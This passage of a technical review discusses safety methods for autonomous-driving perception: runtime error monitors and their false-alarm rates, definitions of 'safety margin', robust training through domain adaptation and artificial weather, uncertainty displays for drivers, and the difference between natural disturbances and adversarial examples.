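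The choice of training outliers also affects the results. In the main experiments, they came from Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn, with the overlapping images removed. With ImageNet pictures instead, the average AUROC fell from 0.974 to 0.904. None of the datasets consists of driving scenes, so a carmaker would have to find suitable outliers and repeat the tests on road images.

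When outliers are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most alarms false. If 100,000 frames include 100 outliers and the detector catches 95 of them, a false alarm rate of 3.62% produces about 3,616 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 39 is real. At 30.07%, there are about 30,040 false alarms, and about one alarm in 317 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be below 0.1%.

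At 30 frames a second, 100,000 frames is less than an hour of driving. Successive frames look alike, so many of the false alarms would merge into longer interruptions, and requiring several alarms in a row would filter out fewer of them than one might hope.

### An unfamiliar input is not the same as an error

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that out-of-distribution detectors detect the wrong thing. Such a detector raises needless alarms when the model handles unfamiliar images correctly, and it misses the errors the model makes on familiar ones. It is also unclear which images count as unfamiliar. In one of their examples, brightening the test images lowers a classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. If the brightened images count as out-of-distribution, a perfect detector rejects about four correct answers for every wrong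 one. They propose judging a monitor by whether it rejects the model's errors, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection.

To test the objection, they simulated a perfect outlier detector using the known labels. They tried it with two network architectures and 27 sets of outliers, including new classes, altered images and deliberate attacks. On new classes, which a model can never classify correctly, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the model's errors in the median test. It did worse on the altered images and the attacks.

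The proportion would be much higher on a road where outliers are rare. Before outlier training, the CIFAR-10 classifier with reject classes had an error rate of 4.72% on normal images. At that rate, the 99,900 normal frames in the example above would contain about 4,715 errors. The 100 outliers could add at most 100 more, so a perfect outlier detector would catch at most about 2% of all errors.

This is a strong objection to relying on outlier detection alone, but Mohseni and colleagues also recommend detectors for errors on familiar inputs. The reject-class detector helps with some of these errors too, because it tends to reject ambiguous normal images, which lowers the error rate on those it accepts.

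A later paper co-authored by Guérin, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), gives outlier detection a more limited role. It tests three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One checks that the aircraft is within the operational design domain, another checks for images whose properties, such as brightness, are unusual, and the third checks for unusual activity inside the network. Without monitors, the network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 images.

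The image monitor and the internal monitor each caught errors on about 4% of all images. The image monitor rejected correct results on 15.0% of the images, compared with 6.6% for the internal monitor, which supports Guérin's view. However, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images with heavy artificial noise, and there the image monitor caught every error while the internal monitor caught very few.

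Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors on the original images, but they also rejected correct results on 31.1% of the images. Dario and colleagues consider this loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

### Monitors for driving perception in 2025 and 2026

Recent monitors for driving mostly try to predict the detector's errors directly, as Guérin advised. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) combines information from several layers of a camera-based detector to predict whether the detector has missed an object in the current frame. Its monitor reached AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.91 on two sets of driving images. But a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a monitor will work well at the threshold a car would use. In the case with the highest AUROC, the monitor overlooked 21% of the frames with a missed object at the chosen threshold, while an older method overlooked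 6%.

Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor uses earlier frames as well as the current one. It summarises a lidar detector's internal activity over four successive frames, spanning 1.5 seconds, to detect missed road users in a corridor ahead of the car. Analysing the sequence takes only 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so the computing time that worried Mohseni and colleagues is no longer a general objection to monitors.

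Accuracy is the bigger problem. When the monitor catches 95% of the frames with a missed object, it also raises an alarm on 75.9% of the frames without one, compared with 81.8% for a version without memory. The test set had 918 frames with a miss and 5,101 without, so the monitor raises about 872 correct alarms and 3,872 false ones. The result is much worse than 3.62%, but the task is also harder, because a road scene with one overlooked cyclist looks almost the same as one without an error.

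Two other studies report better figures under narrower conditions. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compares a detector's internal features with those of DINO, a large general-purpose vision model, and rejects images where the two differ too much. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the share of people detected in the accepted images rose from 64.3% to 84.5%. The test used everyday photographs, and the 84.5% figure excludes people in the rejected images.

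In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a monitor caught 29 of 31 unreported failures in 100 difficult scenarios and raised no false alarms in 100 normal driving scenarios. With only 100 normal scenarios, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% at 95% confidence.

A monitor that takes the traffic situation into account could raise fewer false alarms. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Dreossi and others in which an obstacle detector's errors are dangerous only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. A monitor could ignore a probable error about a parked car far from the planned path but react strongly to one about a pedestrian near that path. Ferreira and colleagues found no monitor for learned perception that used the traffic situation in this way.

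### When there is no driver to take over

An alarm's usefulness depends on the response to it. Mohseni and colleagues mostly assume that a driver will take control, which Hecker and colleagues recognise as a problem. A driver who rarely has to intervene gets bored but must still watch the road closely enough to act at once, and the problem gets worse as the automation improves. Hecker and colleagues' system predicts failures two seconds ahead. In that time, a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers 56 metres, and the driver has to notice the alarm, understand the scene and choose what to do.

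A driverless car has to reach a safe state by itself. In what is usually called a minimal risk manoeuvre, the car slows down and stops, preferably away from traffic. Zimmermann and colleagues also mention asking a human operator for help. Getting help from a remote operator takes time and a working connection, so the car needs a safe way to behave while it waits.

False alarms are therefore more serious without a driver. A driver can glance at the road and dismiss one, but a driverless car that stopped for every false alarm would be useless, and dangerous if it stopped on a motorway. The car could sensibly respond to a doubtful alarm by slowing down and leaving more room, and stop only when the evidence is stronger.

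The car also needs perception to carry out the manoeuvre. If the monitor has just detected that the camera network is unreliable, the car can't safely rely on that network alone to find a gap on the hard shoulder. It needs a second source of information that is unlikely to fail in the same way, such as the conventional obstacle detection that Salay and Czarnecki proposed.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a design of this kind. One monitor compares the outputs of different perception models, and another checks for unfamiliar scenes. Either can trigger an automatic switch to a simpler, deterministic driving path. The developers had tested each monitor separately but had not yet validated the switch.

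## Safety margin: keeping performance when conditions change

Monitors deal with errors after a network has made them. Mohseni and colleagues recommend reducing the number of errors through robust training, which aims to keep a model accurate in conditions that differ from its training data. They group these techniques under "safety margin", a term that already had two other meanings.

### Three meanings of "safety margin"

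In engineering, a safety margin is spare capacity, so a larger one is better. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, gives the example of the minimum distance between aircraft in flight. He lists five things that safety reserves guard against: higher loads than expected, worse materials than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can't easily put probabilities on the last three, so reserves also protect them against mistakes in their calculations. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, sort 24 safety principles into the four strategies that Varshney applied to machine learning.

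Varshney translates the margin into a formula:

$$\max_{\theta}\,\bigl(R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta)\bigr)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the unknown conditions, $R(h,\theta)$ is the model's expected error in those conditions, and $R^*(\theta)$ is the error of the best possible model for them. The margin is the largest gap between these two errors under any conditions, so a smaller margin is better.

Mohseni and colleagues define the margin as the difference between a model's performance in training and in real use. A smaller margin is therefore better here too, although they also describe robust training as "improving" the margin, as if a larger one were better.

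Suppose a detector makes errors on 2% of clear frames and 12% of foggy ones, while the best possible detector would make errors on 1% and 8%. The detector's excess error is one percentage point in clear weather and four in fog, so Varshney's margin is four points no matter how rare fog is. The paper's margin depends on how common fog is. Suppose all the training images were clear and the training error was 2%. If a tenth of the driving is in fog, the operational error is 3% and the margin is one point. If half the driving is in fog, the operational error is 7% and the margin is five points.

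Both measures can make a poor detector look good. A detector that is wrong on 30% of frames in all conditions has a margin of zero by the paper's definition. The best possible detector has a margin of zero by Varshney's, even though it is wrong on 8% of foggy frames. To calculate spare capacity, engineers would need to know how many errors the rest of the car can tolerate. If the limit were 15%, the detector in the example would have three percentage points to spare in fog. Varshney's maximum also covers only the conditions included in $\theta$, so it offers less protection than Hansson's reserves against problems nobody has thought of.

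### Removing altitude, view and darkness from a detector's features

Domain shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. One remedy is adversarial domain adaptation, in which developers combine labelled images from one domain, such as clear weather, with unlabelled images from another, such as fog. They train the network to produce internal features that don't reveal which domain an image came from. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) cites a detector whose score on artificially fogged street scenes rose from 18.8 to 27.6 with this method. Developers have to retrain the detector for each new shift.

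The vehicle detector for drones in *Delving into Robust Object Detection from Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Wu, Suresh and colleagues, 2019) deals with many shifts at once. Mohseni and colleagues present it as one of their own three systems, although Zhangyang Wang is the only author the two papers share. The detector's first part, $f_T$, turns an image into features. A second part, $f_O$, uses these features to find vehicles, while three predictors use them to estimate the drone's altitude, its viewing angle and the weather. The labels for the predictors are easy to get, because a drone can record its altitude, and its position and the time are enough to look up the weather.

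Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the algorithm adjusts $f_T$ and $f_O$ to make this sum small:

$$L_O + \sum_{i=1}^{3} \gamma_i L_{ne,i}$$

$L_O$ measures the errors in finding vehicles. $L_{ne,i}$ is smallest when predictor $i$ gives every option the same probability, for example one third each for low, medium and high altitude. The weights $\gamma_i$ control how strongly training removes each kind of information. In the second step, the algorithm retrains the predictors until each is more than 90% accurate on the training data. Without this step, a predictor might fail because it was weak, even though the features still contained information about altitude.

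Wu and colleagues tested the detector on UAVDT, a collection of about 41,000 drone images. The table gives average precision, a score from 0 to 100 calculated across all confidence thresholds. A higher score means the detector finds more of the vehicles with fewer false detections.

| Images | Ordinary detector | Altitude removed | Altitude, view and weather removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45.64 | 45.92 | 47.91 |
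| Day | 45.63 | 47.32 | 45.91 |
| Night | 52.14 | 45.82 | 64.16 |
| Low altitude | 68.14 | 66.38 | 74.84 |
| High altitude | 18.70 | 15.69 | 20.55 |

Removing all three kinds of information helped greatly at night but hardly at all by day. Removing only altitude lowered the scores at high altitude and at night, and three of the four weights Wu and colleagues tried for it also lowered the overall score. One plausible reason is that altitude determines how large a vehicle looks, so a network without this information may have more trouble recognising vehicles that look small. Developers therefore can't assume that information about the conditions is useless for the task.

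Two further tests support the method. When Wu and colleagues rewarded the network for predicting the conditions correctly, the overall score was 45.69, compared with 46.81 for the adversarial version. They also reused the trained features on a second drone collection, retraining only the final layer. The vehicle score was 79.50, compared with 75.27 for features from ordinary training and 76.80 for a detector trained entirely on the second collection.

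The evidence that the detector works in bad weather is much weaker. Mohseni and colleagues describe it as robust to weather, but in the main test "weather" meant only day or night. Wu and colleagues had dropped the foggy images because there were too few.

### Adding artificial fog, snow and noise

Data augmentation is a simpler approach, in which developers alter copies of their training images and keep the labels. A car in fog is still a car in the same place, so nobody has to label the new image. For sensor noise, the developers add a random number to each pixel. For fog, they can use a physical model that mixes the colour $J$ of each pixel with the colour $A$ of the fog:

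$$I = tJ + (1-t)A, \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the object and $\beta$ is the density of the fog. With a visibility of 100 metres, $\beta$ is about 0.03 per metre. A car 10 metres away then keeps about 74% of its own colour, and one 50 metres away keeps about 22%. Snow is harder to express in a formula, so developers often use image libraries with graded settings. For example, the benchmark in *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) tests driving models on three severities of artificial snow and simulates snowfall separately for lidar.

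Mohseni and colleagues also recommend erasing random patches of an image to prepare a network for partly hidden objects, and changing the image's textures so that the network relies more on shapes.

Augmentation with artificial weather cannot fully reproduce the noise and sensor artefacts of real bad weather, according to *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026). *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) compared artificial and real training images for segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian. The score measures the overlap with the correct regions. A network adapted to clear scenes scored 78.57 in clear conditions and 57.81 at night. Artificial images of bad conditions added 2.67 points at night, while real images of all conditions added 4.31. The artificial images therefore gave about 60% of the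 benefit of real ones at night, and about 44% over all conditions. Even with real training images, the night score was almost 17 points below the clear one.

### How much driving perception still degrades

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime images and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes. Scores fell by as much as 62.9% at night. That drop probably overstates the effect of darkness, because the training and test images came from different collections with different roads and cameras. The night images also contain only 22 trucks, which count as much towards the score as the 2,000 cars.

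Taylor and colleagues compare day and night within one dataset, using a single confidence threshold, as a car would. They set the threshold so that a general-purpose detector missed about 20% of objects on clear days. At night, the detector missed 28 to 36% at the same threshold. Separate night thresholds brought the misses back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false detections per image. A planner could hardly use such output, so adjusting the threshold doesn't replace a better detector or a second sensor.

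They also propose a rule that makes this trade-off explicit. If a developer accepts $\lambda$ false detections to avoid one miss, and a box has probability $p$ of being a real object, the expected loss is $\lambda p$ for dropping the box and $1-p$ for keeping it. The car should keep the box if $p \geq 1/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 9$, it keeps every box that is at least 10% likely to be real. The rule depends on accurate probabilities, which are hardest to get in unfamiliar conditions.

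End-to-end driving models need a different test because they output a path. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested a version of NVIDIA's Alpamayo on 1,996 driving scenes, adding artificial noise, fog and lighting changes. The average distance between the planned path and the one actually driven was 2.00 metres with clean images, 2.09 in dense fog and 2.30 in the heaviest noise.

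Paths in single scenes changed more than these small averages suggest. In dense fog, 47.3% of the paths differed from the clean-image path by more than 5 metres on a measure that combines the differences at all 64 points. Spread evenly, a 5-metre difference is about 0.6 metres at each point, which can matter in a narrow lane. Some of the new paths may have been as good as the old ones, which would explain why the average error barely rose. Six standard image-cleaning methods brought no statistically significant improvement.

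Combining sensors looks more promising. The detector in *DepthFusion* (2025) uses both camera and lidar. Its score of about 70 fell by an average of 6.68 points under simulated corruptions and by less than 3 points in simulated weather.

The studies disagree about which conditions are worst. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports the greatest effects from fog and low sun, whereas the segmentation network above scored higher in fog than in clear weather. Differences in the scenes and in the density of the fog may explain some of this. Priyadershi and Frtunikj's two fog settings correspond to visibilities of about 500 and 100 metres. A manufacturer that wants to include fog in the operational design domain therefore needs to specify and test a minimum visibility.

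### Showing people how certain the car is

Drivers can allow for weaker perception if they know about it. Mohseni and colleagues suggest a live display of the model's uncertainty about nearby vehicles and its planned path. They classify this as a procedural safeguard, meant to prevent misuse of the system by drivers who lack instructions or don't understand its limits. Varshney's version of the strategy also includes public audits of code and data. He considers open code insufficient on its own because a learned system's behaviour depends as much on its data as on its code.

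The evidence on displays for drivers is mixed. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) summarises several experiments. In one, a simple human-like symbol for uncertainty increased drivers' awareness of the situation and their trust. In another, by Helldin and colleagues, drivers who saw uncertainty as abstract bars took control sooner but trusted the automation less. A third used augmented reality to show how the car had classified its surroundings, which improved awareness without changing trust or mental effort.

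Lower trust can be appropriate. If the car is driving into fog that its detector handles poorly, the driver should trust the car less and take over sooner. Experiments would need to compare people's trust with the car's error rate to show whether a display improves safety.

*Uncertainty on Display* (2025) tested ways of showing pedestrians at a crossing how confident a car was in its decision to yield. An explicit display worked better than hints in the car's movement, and people viewed the car more positively when it showed higher confidence. If that confidence were misplaced, the display could encourage someone to step in front of the car.

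Displays also work only when people have time to react. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, note that human intervention suits decisions made over long time scales, while decisions made in milliseconds need automatic protection. An uncertainty display could help a driver decide to take over before entering a fog bank, but it could not help the driver correct a single failure to detect a pedestrian in time.

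### Natural disturbance and deliberate attack

Mohseni and colleagues treat errors from fog or a faulty sensor as safety problems and errors from deliberate manipulation as security problems. The best-known manipulation is the adversarial example, an image altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong answer.

This division makes sense because attackers, unlike fog, adapt to new defences, so past failure rates are a poor guide to future attacks. Priyadershi and Frtunikj also leave out deliberate attacks that exploit a network's internal calculations. They argue that SOTIF requires robustness to the conditions in the operational design domain. In their view, bad weather is part of routine driving, while such attacks remain largely confined to academic research.

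The objection is that both kinds of error can come from the same weakness. If a few marks on a stop sign make a network miss it, the danger is the same whether a vandal or a passing lorry left them. Hansson describes a similar dispute about whether bridge designers are responsible for criminal uses of a bridge. Designers can often solve problems that later users can't, but they can't foresee every misuse. When a network has a known weakness, the case for holding its developers responsible seems stronger, because only they can retrain the network.

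A network that copes with natural noise may still be open to attack. Suppose a network computes its score by adding 5,000 pixel values and subtracting another 5,000. Random changes of one unit per pixel mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 100. An attacker who knows which pixels are added and which are subtracted can make every one-unit change push the score in the same direction, shifting it by 10,000. Developers therefore need separate tests for noise and for attacks.

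### The 2022 taxonomy

Mohseni and Wang, with four other co-authors, expanded the short paper into a survey, *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021), whose 2022 version reviews 300 papers. They replaced "safety margin" with "enhancing performance and robustness", which avoids the confusion between a reserve and a gap. They also replaced "safe fail" with "run-time error detection", a more accurate name for methods that raise an alarm but don't bring the car to a safe state.

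The survey also covers methods for resisting and detecting adversarial attacks. It classes attackers as a security threat, but includes these methods because they make the model more dependable whatever causes the disturbance. It warns that techniques for one kind of robustness often don't help with another. Li and colleagues, cited in the survey, found that some of the best training methods for one type of shift made models less robust to others.

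The survey defines several terms more precisely than the 2019 paper. It uses "generalisation error" in its standard sense, the expected error on new data from the same source, instead of the gap between training and test error. It also divides distribution shift into types. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for a given input does not, as when the same streets get dark. In label shift, the frequency of the classes changes, as when a car trained on motorways enters a town full of pedestrians.

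The most important change is in scope. Mohseni et al. define dependability as a model's ability to keep its prediction errors low, and safety as a property of the whole system. They say their survey covers only dependability.

*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* recommends limiting what learned components may do and combining several strategies, since no single strategy can prevent every error. Hansson likewise argues for several safety barriers in engineering generally. He gives the example of the *Titanic*, whose watertight compartments did not justify carrying too few lifeboats.
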